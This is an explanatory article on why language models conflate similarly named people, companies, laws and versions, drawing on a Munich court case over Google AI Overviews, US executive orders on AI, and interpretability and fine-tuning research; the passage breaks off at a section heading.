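# How language models conflate laws, documents and entities with similar names

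## What it means for a model to conflate two things

A language model conflates two similar items when it attributes facts about one to the other, or treats the two as one. The items may be two people who share a name, two drafts of a bill, two releases of a program, or two companies whose names differ by a few letters. Models can make this error both when they answer from memory and when they summarise documents. It is hard to spot because the misplaced fact is often true of something else.

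In LG München I (2026), a case before a regional court in Munich, the plaintiffs were a publishing house that sells through an online shop called Verlagshaus24 and a subsidiary that publishes under the name GeraMond. When someone typed "Verlagshaus24" into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam". On 20 January, that search returned an AI Overview, the machine-written summary that Google shows with its search results. It began with "Yes" and described Verlagshaus24 as notorious for dubious business practices, especially subscription traps, with the names of two other companies, Medienverlag 24 and SEO Dienstleistungs-GmbH, in brackets. A second search six days later produced the words "also known as Medienverlag24" and a warning about "Premium Gold" packages that appeared on customers' bills after phone calls.

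The publishers submitted an affidavit that they had no connection with the other companies, and Google offered nothing substantial against it. The court then compared the overviews with the pages they linked to, none of which connected the publishers with the other companies. The first page listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers, and the court concluded that the claim about bills after phone calls recognisably came from that article. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, described the error as linking the plaintiffs with information about other, "genuinely shady" companies. By the time of the hearing, the same search produced overviews with an explicit warning not to confuse the two businesses.

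On 28 May the court held Google directly liable and ordered it to stop spreading most of the disputed claims or face fines of up to €250,000 per breach. It reasoned that the overviews were Google's own content because they reworded and restructured the results and included statements that appeared in none of those results. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, called the falsehood "ordinary enough" but the theory of liability unusual.

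Courts may yet reject that theory. Foo (2026), in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, reported for Reuters on 12 June that Google would appeal and that it regarded the case as one of "specific and narrow errors". The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* adds that a Berlin court had just reached the opposite view in a different context, treating AI Overviews as another form of search result. The Munich judgment was still open to appeal when the trade publication PPC Land later described the written reasons in *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The proceedings were for interim relief, which requires a credible showing rather than full proof. But the comparison between the overviews and their sources does not depend on who is liable, and few public cases document a conflation so closely.

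### Conflation, fabrication and staleness

PPC Land describes the court's main finding as one of fabrication, meaning claims that appear in no source. That fits the words "also known as", which no linked page supports. It fits the phone-call bills less well, because someone had published that complaint about another company and the overview applied it to the wrong company.

In a pure fabrication the fact belongs to nothing: a model cites a court case that nobody brought, or a book that nobody wrote. In a conflation the fact has an owner, and the model hands it to a neighbour. One answer can contain both errors, and in Munich the invented link between the companies let the borrowed complaint look relevant. It may also have produced further false claims. The first overview accused the publisher of operating under changing names to avoid identification, and gave the names of the other companies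 as examples. Anyone who starts from the premise that several companies are one will naturally read their separate names as aliases. (This is an inference about how the text came to be. Google pointed to forum posts that complained about changes of name and web address at the publisher itself, so the merger need not be the only origin.)

Conflation is harder to catch than fabrication when checking an answer. A reader who searches for a fabricated court case finds nothing, which is a warning, but a search for a conflated fact turns up a real page containing the real claim, and a hurried reader will take that as confirmation. The reader also has to check whom or what the page is about. According to LG München I, Google could have made this check by comparing the overview with the pages beneath it, without contacting their owners.

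Staleness is also different from conflation. A model is stale when it has seen only one version of something and that version is out of date. Its answer was once correct, and newer text would fix it. Conflation can happen when the model has seen both versions or has both in its context, and newer text may make it worse by adding another version to confuse. A single wrong answer often doesn't show which problem occurred. If a model gives the old penalty for breaking a law, it may never have seen the new figure, or it may have seen both and mixed them up. To find out, one has to ask about each version separately.

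### Three kinds of confusable items

Different entities can have the same name. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Obama", which can refer to Barack or Michelle Obama depending on the context. The words that refer to an entity in a text are called a mention, and a mention like this one is ambiguous. The paper also describes variability, where one entity has several names, such as the team called both "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby". Ambiguity can lead to a false merge, which treats two entities as one, and variability can lead to a false split, which treats one entity as two. A system that avoids merging whenever it can will split too much, so both errors have to be counted.

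In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026), human checkers approved a merge of "MBTA" with "Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority" and approved keeping apart two different entities that were both called "Brother Jack". They rejected a merge of GSettings, the interface through which Linux programs read and write their settings, with dconf, which is typically the underlying component that stores them. Similar names are a common cause of false merges, but things with dissimilar names can also be wrongly merged when they appear together and do related work, as these two do.

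Models can also conflate successive versions of a law, document or product, which keep the same name or number while their contents change. Such a set of versions is a version family. A bill in June and the same bill in December are stages of one bill, so the model is in a sense right to treat them as one thing. It errs when it attaches a fact to the wrong stage or answers as though there were only one. Because the versions share a name, a good answer often needs to give a date.

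The remaining kind consists of different items with nearly identical names, such as Verlagshaus24 and Medienverlag24. *When the Text Is Silent* (November 2026) tested three models on public figures and on slightly misspelled versions of their names. The models recognised nearly all the figures and reliably took the misspelled names to mean the famous person. A user wants this when the misspelling is a typing error, but it is conflation when the unusual spelling is somebody else's real name. The result does not show how often models mistake a real person for a famous one in this way.

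All of these are near-duplicates, which are distinct items with almost the same name or text. The categories can overlap. For example, a software company may release version 4.1 and version 4.1 Pro, which have nearly identical names and belong to the same version family.

### Executive orders and a bill as a running example

Four US executive orders on artificial intelligence illustrate the difficulty, because they were issued close together, share much of their vocabulary and have five-digit numbers that are easy to mix up.

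| Order | Signed | President | Subject | Status at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14110 | 30 October 2023 | Biden | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
| 14141 | 14 January 2025 | Biden | AI infrastructure | Revoked on 23 July 2025 |
| 14179 | 23 January 2025 | Trump | Removing barriers to American leadership in AI | In force |
| 14365 | 11 December 2025 | Trump | A national policy framework for AI | In force |

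Order 14110 required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the federal government. Trump revoked it in Order 14148, a general order that cancelled dozens of Biden's measures on many subjects. Three days later, Trump issued Order 14179, which set a new AI policy and called for an action plan. Because 14179 is the Trump order about AI and briefly refers to 14110 as revoked, it is easy to credit 14179 with the revocation that 14148 made.

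Conflation differs from staleness and fabrication, as the executive orders on AI show. A model whose training text ends in 2024 will describe Executive Order 14110 as current policy because its information is stale. A model that describes an AI order no president ever signed has fabricated it. A model that was trained on both 14110 and 14179 has conflated them if it answers that Trump's order, 14179, requires companies to report safety tests, which was a requirement of 14110.

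New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is an example of one name covering different versions of a law. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the basis of agreed amendments that cut those maximums to $1 million and $3 million. An article from the summer of 2025 and one from 2026 can therefore give penalties for "the RAISE Act" that differ by a factor of ten, and both can be accurate about the version they describe. A model that combines the penalty from one version with the date of the other has conflated the two, and its answer matches neither.

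Much of the direct experimental evidence on conflation concerns people, statutes and software versions. Conclusions about executive orders, bills or releases of AI models are usually inferences from this evidence, and they are stronger when the items resemble those that researchers tested.

### Where a model's facts come from

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, short pieces such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a few digits. Training adjusts the model's weights, which number in the billions or more, so that the model gives high probability to the token that actually came next in a very large body of text. To write an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole passage of n tokens is the product of these steps:

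P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given the tokens before it. Nothing in the formula stands for the person, company or law that the passage is about. If the model identifies which one the passage refers to, it must do so while computing these probabilities.

Tokens also affect how different two names are to a model. Some tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, divide long numbers into groups of three digits from the left. The numbers 14110, 14141, 14148 and 14179 then all begin with the token "141" and differ only in the two-digit token after it.

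A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall from its weights without consulting a document. This knowledge does not consist of entries that one can look up. *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with GPT-3, which gave "London" a probability of 83% as the continuation of "Alan Turing was born in". For the citizenship of the computer scientist Yann LeCun, it gave France 67% and Canada 26%, although LeCun is a citizen of France and the United States. GPT-3 produced the correct and the incorrect country by the same calculation, and only their probabilities distinguished them. Because all facts share one set of weights, facts about similar names can interfere with one another.

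Many systems supplement this memory with search. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches documents related to the question and places them in the model's input, and the model writes its answer with those documents at hand. AI Overviews work on this general pattern. The search often relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and an embedding program aims to place texts of similar meaning close together. A common measure of closeness between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

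cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is near 1 when the lists point in almost the same direction. Two executive orders on AI policy will tend to score high against the same question, so a search that ranks documents by this score may return the wrong one. Even when the search returns the right documents, the model still has to keep their subjects apart.

### The step that answer-writing leaves out

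Engineers worked on this problem long before chatbots. They call it entity disambiguation, the task of deciding which of several possible entities a mention refers to. A classical system does this in separate stages. Suppose it has to process the sentence "The AI executive order made companies report their safety tests."

The system first finds the mention, here "the AI executive order". It then lists candidates from a knowledge base, a structured database of entities and facts about them. The candidates would include orders 14110, 14141 and 14179. Finally, it compares the rest of the sentence with the database's facts about each candidate. The reference to safety tests favours 14110, so the system links the mention to that order's identifier. Many systems can also return "none of these" when no candidate fits.

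This procedure fails fairly often. The right candidate may be missing from the list, or a short sentence may not contain enough information to identify it. But an engineer can see in the list that two candidates scored almost the same, and have the system ask the user which one they meant. After a candidate is chosen, the facts come from its entry alone, so the mention of 14110 in the text of 14179 cannot make the system attribute the earlier order's reporting requirement to the later one.

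A model goes through no explicit stage of this kind when it writes an answer. Razniewski and colleagues observed in 2021 that language models are good at using context to tell word senses apart, but that this happens latently, inside the network, and can't easily be made a step in a query. As a result, they argued, the models "mix up facts from distinct entities that share surface forms", that is, entities whose names look the same in writing. When they gave GPT-3 the words "Turing was a famous", its likely continuations included "mathematician", "computer" and "code". "Mathematician" fits Alan Turing, while "computer" fits the Turing machine, his abstract model of computation. The model could rank the next word without first identifying which Turing the sentence was about.

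Several of their other prompts produced similar errors. When asked to continue a phrase about awards that Alan Turing had won, GPT-3 put the Turing Award first, which is named after him and which he never received. For "Alan Turing and his wife", the top answer was Sara Turing, his mother's name, although Wikidata, a public knowledge base, explicitly records that he had no spouse. GPT-3 also gave Warrington as the town where he died, but he died in Wilmslow. The researchers suggested that news reports of a memorial plaque at 2 Warrington Crescent in London might have caused this error, but added that nobody could be certain, since the model keeps no record of where a fact came from.

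A knowledge base does not disambiguate by itself either, as Razniewski and colleagues acknowledged. Somebody has to link the mention to the entry, but the knowledge base then keeps the facts separate. Their position paper relies on hand-picked prompts to one model, now long outdated, so it gives no error rate and is weak evidence of how often current models confuse the Turings. Its structural observation remains more relevant than its examples. Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, where they can list the possible orders and choose one, but ordinary generation does not require this step, and a model can produce a fluent answer without it.

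Even a small model can do the comparison well when it is the whole task. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) tested whether models could tell if two records referred to the same real-world entity. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, reached an F1 score of 94.95% with a hand-written prompt. (F1 combines the share of claimed matches that are correct with the share of true matches that the model finds.) The prompt's instructions were to look for contradictions, such as different dates or conflicting identification numbers, and to treat the records as one entity if the model found none.

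This result does not carry over directly to writing answers, because the model was given records already in pairs and asked directly whether they referred to the same thing. The default in the prompt also suits records with gaps and variant spellings better than near-duplicates, since two companies with similar names and little else on file would count as one. Still, the score suggests that a model that conflates two items in an answer may be able to tell them apart. In the Munich case, asking the model directly whether the law firm's article concerned Verlagshaus24 might have prevented the error.

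## How facts about similar names interfere in a model's weights

A model that can tell two records apart when both are in its context may still confuse them when recalling them from its weights. Facts about similar names can interfere with each other during recall, or earlier, when training adds a new fact to weights that already store many others.

### How a model recalls a fact

The tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, cuts the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". None of these pieces stands for the sprinter. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, its representation, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. At every position, layer ℓ adds two terms to the representation x that it receives:

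xℓ = xℓ₋₁ + aℓ + mℓ

The term a comes from attention, which copies information from earlier positions in the text. The term m comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. Information moves only forward through the text, so the last token of a name is the first position that can hold information from the whole name.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced what happens next in GPT-2 and GPT-J, which have 1.5 and 6 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They gave each model about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is Apple. Then they blocked connections between words and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. Blocking the connections from the name to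 the final position, where the model predicts the answer, lowered the probability by up to 60% in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the connections to that position from the other words, which express the relation (here, ownership), lowered it by 35% to 45% in earlier layers.

From these and related tests, they described recall in three steps. First, early MLP layers add many associated words to the representation of the name's last token. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Next, information about the relation moves to the final position of the prompt. Finally, attention in the upper layers uses the relation to extract the matching attribute from the name's enriched representation, a pattern that appeared in about 70% of the predictions.

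The order of these steps matters for conflation. The model gathers facts at the name before it has combined the name with the question. If the representation of one name closely resembles that of another, the early layers may load some of the neighbour's facts too, and the later layers will read from the mixture. (Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, so this is an inference about how errors could arise.)

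*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) complicates earlier findings. It tested 2,000 correctly answered prompts on each of two newer models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. On average, the name's representation contained enough information to produce the right answer by about layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. But several layers, often with gaps between them, had to act on the name to retrieve a given fact. For more than 80% of facts, the researchers could force the model to use a second set of layers that also produced the answer.

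Hochman and colleagues also looked for the point where a model identifies who a prompt is about. They copied the representation of a name into a different prompt and checked whether the model could write the full name from it. This worked at some layer along the main path in only 12.9% of cases for LLaMA and 9.1% for Qwen, although the models had answered all the original prompts correctly. The method may miss identities that the network encodes in another form, but the result fits the earlier observation that a model can produce a fact without a distinct step that identifies its subject.

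The relation in a prompt also raises the probability of certain answers, whoever the subject is. In prompts about which sport an athlete plays, *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found some attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) that respond mainly to the athlete and others that respond mainly to the words "plays the sport of". The second type raises the probability of many sports at once. The model's answer is the sum of all these contributions, each of which also supports wrong answers. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) found that, at the final position, the relation takes effect in the middle layers and the particular entity only in late ones. These findings suggest why conflated answers look plausible. If the contribution from the name is weak or comes from a similar name, the relation still ensures an answer of the right type, such as a penalty when the question is about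 a penalty.

Other words in a prompt can help determine which of several facts about a name a model retrieves. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied questions whose answer depends on a year. In four models, the year changed the representation of the last token of the name, so that later layers read out the fact for that year. The year also acted directly on the final position in the prompt. A date in the question is therefore part of how a model selects a fact, which matters for documents with several versions, such as successive drafts of a bill.

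### Do models keep different entities apart?

If neighbouring representations interfere with each other, it matters how well models separate them. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* measured this separation in five models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2 13B, using about 160,000 sentences that mention some 7,900 entities. The researchers averaged the representations of each entity's mentions, assigned each mention to the nearest average, and compared the resulting clusters with the entities the mentions actually referred to.

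Two measures describe the result. Purity is the share of a cluster that belongs to its most common entity, and it falls when the model mixes entities together. Inverse purity is the share of an entity's mentions that land in its own cluster, and it falls when the model scatters one entity. Suppose a text mentions the country of Georgia ten times, and the cluster for the country catches nine of those mentions plus three of the US state. Purity is then 9/12, or 0.75, and inverse purity is 9/10, or 0.9. The study combines the two into an F1 score, here about 0.82:

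F1 = 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity)

When one name could refer to several entities, the models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 on a summary of F1 across easier and harder cases, while a baseline that gives each spelling a single fixed representation scored 0.375. When one entity had several names, the models scored between 0.66 and 0.8. The models take a few layers to separate entities that share a name. In Llama-2 7B, mentions of the two Georgias are mixed together at the input, because the word is the same, but form distinct groups by layer 8. Over all ambiguous names, the model's score rose from 0.38 at the input to 0.87 at layer 8.

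These figures somewhat overstate how well the model tells the entities apart. The researchers gave the model each sentence twice and used the second occurrence of the name, so the model had already read the words after it. In ordinary use, the sentence that shows which Georgia is meant may come later or never. The researchers also compressed the representations to 20 dimensions with a method that uses the correct labels to find the directions that best separate the entities. The scores show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it when it answers.

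Researchers asked Llama-2 7B for the founding dates and headquarters of 40 organisations under their various names. When an organisation's names looked alike, 71% of the answers agreed, but when the names differed greatly, only 39% did. For example, the model dated the "Red Crescent Society" to 1934 and the "Red Crescent" to 1919. This inconsistency is closer to a false split, where the model treats one organisation as two, than to a false merge.

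In the other test, the researchers inserted the representation of a mention into a prompt that asked Llama-2 13B to choose between the correct entity and its nearest neighbour, such as San Diego and San Francisco. The model was right about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was more accurate on entities with better-separated representations, but the correlation was weak (0.18), so many errors must have other causes. The test could also miss some confusions, because a model that mixes up two people shows no sign of it when only one of them is in the data.

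Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) also studied the early layers, looking at single neurons. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, they searched for the neuron that responds most consistently to each of 200 popular entities. In Qwen2.5-7B, reversing the effect of the Obama neuron cut the model's score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123 but barely changed its score for facts about Donald Trump. Most misspellings of Obama's name activated the same neuron.

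Yona and colleagues' list of neurons includes three pairs they do not discuss, each sharing a top neuron: Japan and the Empire of Japan, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured at the last token. A shared neuron in layer 1 or 2 does not prove that the model confuses the two, since later layers can separate them, as they do for Georgia. Names with the same ending also don't always share a neuron. Mexico and New Mexico, for example, have different ones. The effects were much weaker outside the Qwen family.

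### New cities that erase old ones

The studies above look at finished models. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, examined what happens when a model learns new facts through fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not, and tested it on other known facts that were not in the training set. Accuracy on these held-out facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. There was no such fall when the training set contained no new facts.

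There were three possible explanations. Fine-tuning might teach the model to answer whether or not it knows the answer, the new facts might use up limited storage, or they might interfere with old facts about similar things. To distinguish between these, the researchers invented places and taught the model which country each was in. They made some names by recombining pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee" for the rest. The question, the countries and the training method were the same for both kinds of name.

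At a million new facts, the city-like names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the random identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every scale. The model learned all the invented facts in both cases. A shortage of storage or a general habit of guessing should have caused similar damage with either kind of name. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented or random ones made little difference. Accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points with city-like names and by 4 points with random identifiers.

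Kaplan and colleagues strengthened the case with a graded version of the test. They replaced one or two tokens of each city-like name with pieces of random identifiers, which gave four degrees of resemblance. Before fine-tuning, they measured the average cosine similarity between each group of invented names and real cities. They then taught the model 10,000 facts from each group.

| Type of invented name | Similarity to real cities before fine-tuning | Loss of accuracy on real places |
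|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Forgetting rose with each increase in similarity between the names. The similarities come from the model before it had learned any of the new facts, so the fine-tuning cannot have produced their ordering. The results show that the damage depends on how closely the names resemble each other, not just on whether a name looks like a city, although four points on one type of fact do not establish a general rule.

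### A formula for the interference

To explain the pattern, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's factual memory as an associative memory, a single table of numbers that turns names into answers. Each name x has a key kₓ, which is its internal representation, and each answer y has its own list of numbers u_y. The memory W is the sum, over all stored facts, of the answer's list multiplied by the name's key. To look up a name, the model multiplies W by the name's key and compares the result with each possible answer:

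score of answer y for name x = u_y · W kₓ

The answer with the highest score wins. Learning that a new name j goes with an answer a changes the same table W. It therefore also changes the scores for an old name h, by the amount

δ_y = η u_y · (u_a − ū) × (k_j · k_h)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and ū is the average of the answers' lists, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each answer. The first part, η u_y · (u_a − ū), is the answer term, which depends on the new answer and on the answer whose score is changing. The second part, k_j · k_h, is the overlap between the representations of the two names. If the overlap is zero, learning the new fact does not affect the old one.

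A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. Let the key for Milan be (1, 0), the key for Bergadena (0.8, 0.6) and the key for the random identifier Loc_fcfb46ee (0.1, 0.995). Bergadena's overlap with Milan is 0.8, and Loc_fcfb46ee's is 0.1. Suppose the model gives Italy a score of 2.0 and Greece 1.7 for Milan, and the answer term for a new fact about Greece is 0.5 for Greece and 0 for Italy.

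- If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, Greece's score for Milan rises by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, to 2.1. Greece now beats Italy, and the model has forgotten where Milan is.
- If it learns that Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece, the score rises by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, to 1.75. Italy still wins.

In real training, one training example moves the scores far less, and the effects of many examples partly cancel, but the squared overlaps add up. In the worked example, one close name contributes 0.64 to this sum and one distant name 0.01, so it takes 64 distant names to match one close name. Old facts with a narrow lead over the next answer should also be lost first. The main experiment matched this prediction, as facts the model had known only unreliably lost about 21 points, against 13 for firmly known ones. This makes rarely mentioned items vulnerable. Separately, more frequent knowledge can suppress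 them when the model answers.

The formula gives the right order within each experiment, but not across experiments if the published similarities are used directly. Ten thousand city-like names with a similarity of 0.71 give a sum of about 5,000 (10,000 × 0.71²). A million random identifiers with a similarity of 0.45 give about 200,000, yet they caused at most 4 points of forgetting, compared with 10.3 for the city-like names. This may be because representations in language models tend to share a large common component, which raises the similarity of every pair without making the names easier to confuse. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative and derive it under simplifying assumptions, such as keys that stay fixed during fine-tuning. It explains why overlap should matter, but it does not predict how many facts a model will lose.

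### Self-distillation

The same researchers greatly reduced the forgetting with self-distillation, a method that trains a model to stay close to its own earlier answers. They first fine-tuned the model for one pass on facts it already knew, so that it learned the question format, and kept a frozen copy of it as the teacher. Training then continued on known and new facts together, with two goals:

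total loss = task loss + λ × distillation loss

The task loss is low when the model gives the correct answers, including the new ones. The distillation loss is low when its next-token probabilities stay near the teacher's, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. The model still has to learn that Bergadena is in Greece, but changing its other probabilities more than necessary increases the distillation loss.

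With self-distillation, forgetting fell from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% under ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on held-out facts was 91% with self-distillation, but only 80% to 84% with methods that limit how much the weights change. The formula suggests that these methods do worse because they treat all weight changes of the same size alike, although only some changes disturb the answers for similar names. Consistent with this, holding the teacher's 76 most probable tokens steady at each position was enough, whereas holding 76 random tokens steady did not help.

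The method also worked on ordinary instruction data, where it reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7. It is limited as a remedy for conflation, though, because the teacher is an earlier copy of the same model, and self-distillation preserves any confusion that copy already had.

### Forgetting and conflation are different errors

Kaplan and colleagues counted how often the model stopped giving the correct country for a real place, but not how often the wrong answer was the country of a similar invented name. Their count could therefore include both conflation in the sense used here, such as moving Milan to Greece because of the invented name Bergadena, and simple forgetting, such as moving Milan to Peru for no traceable reason.

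Their measurements inside the model do not settle whether the new names displaced similar existing names or merged with them. During ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 city-like names, the representations of real and invented places moved apart, and the share of candidate answers that the model considered for both fell from about 45% to 17%. That looks more like displacement than merging. But the model's ranking of candidate answers for the invented places became more like its original ranking for the real ones, which suggests merging.

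The evidence is also narrow in scope. The tests with invented names used one model of 1.5 billion parameters and one kind of fact. New facts also damaged old ones in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, where accuracy ended 11 to 12 points below that of models fine-tuned only on known facts. All these models are small by 2026 standards. The evidence also comes entirely from fine-tuning, in which the model learns new facts in a short period after the old ones. In a model's original training, old and new facts recur in mixed order, so the model has repeated chances to repair the damage. The experiments show that similar names compete for the same weights, but not how much of the conflation in today's large models results from this competition.

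### Is "Executive Order 14179" a name or a random identifier?

Kaplan and colleagues found that facts about random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee" were harmless to facts about real cities, whose names look nothing like those identifiers. They did not test whether facts about one such identifier damage facts about another. Their finding therefore doesn't show that the five arbitrary digits in "Executive Order 14179" are harmless, because the relevant comparison is with other executive orders, whose names differ by only a few digits.

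Research on numbers suggests that those digits may not distinguish the orders well. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) asked models to judge how similar pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 are. The judgments reflected both the difference in value and the edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other. 14110 and 14179 are close by both measures, with a difference of 69 and an edit distance of two. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that embedding models often place numbers that look alike closer together than numbers of similar size.

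Medicine, which also uses short codes to identify things, provides weaker evidence. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025) cites a finding by Lee and Lindsey that models represent medical codes too crudely to tell valid codes from invented ones. None of this work concerns laws.

In the city experiment, however, the model learned the countries of a million random identifiers perfectly, even though they all had the same format. A model can therefore keep similar strings distinct when training covers each one thoroughly. Training text rarely covers real executive orders so evenly. Some appear in far more text than others, and articles about one order often discuss another.

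The name "Executive Order 14179" probably affects unrelated facts the way a random identifier would, and facts about other executive orders, especially those on AI, the way a similar name would. A direct test would teach a model facts about invented orders, some with numbers and subjects close to those of real ones, and then count how often it answers with the invented facts when asked about the real orders.

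## How the better-known item displaces the lesser-known one

Two items with similar names rarely appear equally often in training text. For example, the basketball player Michael Jordan appears far more often than the machine-learning scientist Michael Jordan. When facts about similar names interfere in a model's weights, this imbalance partly determines which item's facts appear in the answer.

### Popular namesakes

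Popular namesakes already caused errors in classical entity linking systems, which match mentions in text to entries in a knowledge base. Provatorova, Vakulenko and colleagues (2021) named this effect entity overshadowing in *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes*. One entity overshadows another if they share a name and the first is more common. The researchers took 904 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, found short web passages about a better-known and a lesser-known entity with each name, and ran eight linking systems on the passages. The best F1 score was 0.57 for the better-known entities and 0.35 for the lesser-known ones. Two human annotators averaged 0.96 on a small sample of lesser-known entities whose passages gave enough context.

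Rarity alone does not explain these failures. The linking system GENRE scored 0.93 on rare entities whose names were mostly unambiguous, but 0.26 on lesser-known entities with a famous namesake. The researchers also put each name into sentences that gave no clue to which entity it referred to, to find out which one a system picks by default. Another system, REL, wrongly chose its default in 51% of its answers about lesser-known entities, even though the passages identified the right ones.

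Search tools show the same bias. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021) used questions about entities that share a name, each worded to fit only one of them. For example, a question that mentions playing the trombone fits the musician Abe Lincoln but not the president. On questions about people, the best of four search systems ranked a namesake's page above the correct one 4% of the time when the question was about the most popular person with that name, and 29% of the time when it was about a less popular one. The difference in accuracy grew with the difference in popularity. Most of the accuracy gap disappeared when the researchers gave the correct page to the program that writes the answer. Popularity therefore seems to matter most when a system has to identify the subject itself, as a model does when it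 answers from memory.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested language models directly by keeping multiple-choice questions fixed and changing how famous the wrong options were. Accuracy varied widely as a result. On one question, the model DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct but less famous Marie de' Medici. This shows that a popular answer can displace a lesser-known one even when the two do not share a name.

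### Knowledge overshadowing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, extended the idea from names to whole statements. Knowledge overshadowing occurs when frequent knowledge suppresses rarer knowledge that shares most of its wording. In their formulation, a model learns two sets of true statements. Every statement contains the same shared words, plus some distinguishing words, followed by an answer:

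- frequent set A: shared words + distinguishing words a → answer A
- rare set B: shared words + distinguishing words b → answer B

One illustration pairs "Happy New", which continues with "Year", with "Happy Groundhog", which continues with "Day". If a model continues "Happy Groundhog" with "Year", it has effectively ignored "Groundhog" and relied on "Happy", the word the two phrases share. Both phrases were correct in its training text, and the error comes from attaching the ending of the first to the beginning of the second.

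The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, who wrote *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, a paper by Yi Tay and others. The model named Kaplan, the lead author of a much better-known paper on scaling laws.

To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues use two probabilities. The recall rate RR is the probability that the model gives answer A to a question about A, where it is correct. The hallucination rate HR is the probability that it gives answer A to a question about B, where it is wrong. The relative hallucination rate is

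R = HR / RR

Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 questions about the frequent items, and gives the frequent item's answer to 36 of 100 questions about the rare ones. Then R = 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.4. Dividing by 0.90 corrects for how well the model learned the frequent items' answers, since it can hardly misapply an answer it never learned. R also comes closer to measuring conflation than the forgetting rates that Kaplan and colleagues reported for cities, because it counts a wrong answer only if it is the frequent item's answer.

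Two ratios describe the training text. The popularity ratio P compares the number of frequent statements, m, with the number of rare ones, n. The length ratio L compares the length of the whole prompt, in tokens, with the length of its distinguishing part:

P = m / n

L = (length of shared words + length of distinguishing words) / length of distinguishing words

The researchers count "singer" as the one distinguishing token in the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is" and the other six as shared, so L = (6 + 1) / 1 = 7. Their example of an overshadowed answer is Kim Jong Un, who is famous and North Korean but not a singer.

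The law itself consists of three separate equations, in which S is the number of parameters in the model:

R = α log(P / P₀)  R = β log(L / L₀)  R = γ log(S / S₀)

The constants α, β, γ, P₀, L₀ and S₀ come from fitting the equations to experiments. Each equation describes what happens when one quantity changes and the other two stay fixed. Because of the logarithm, every doubling of P adds the same amount to R, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 raises R as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1.

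### From random tokens to OLMo

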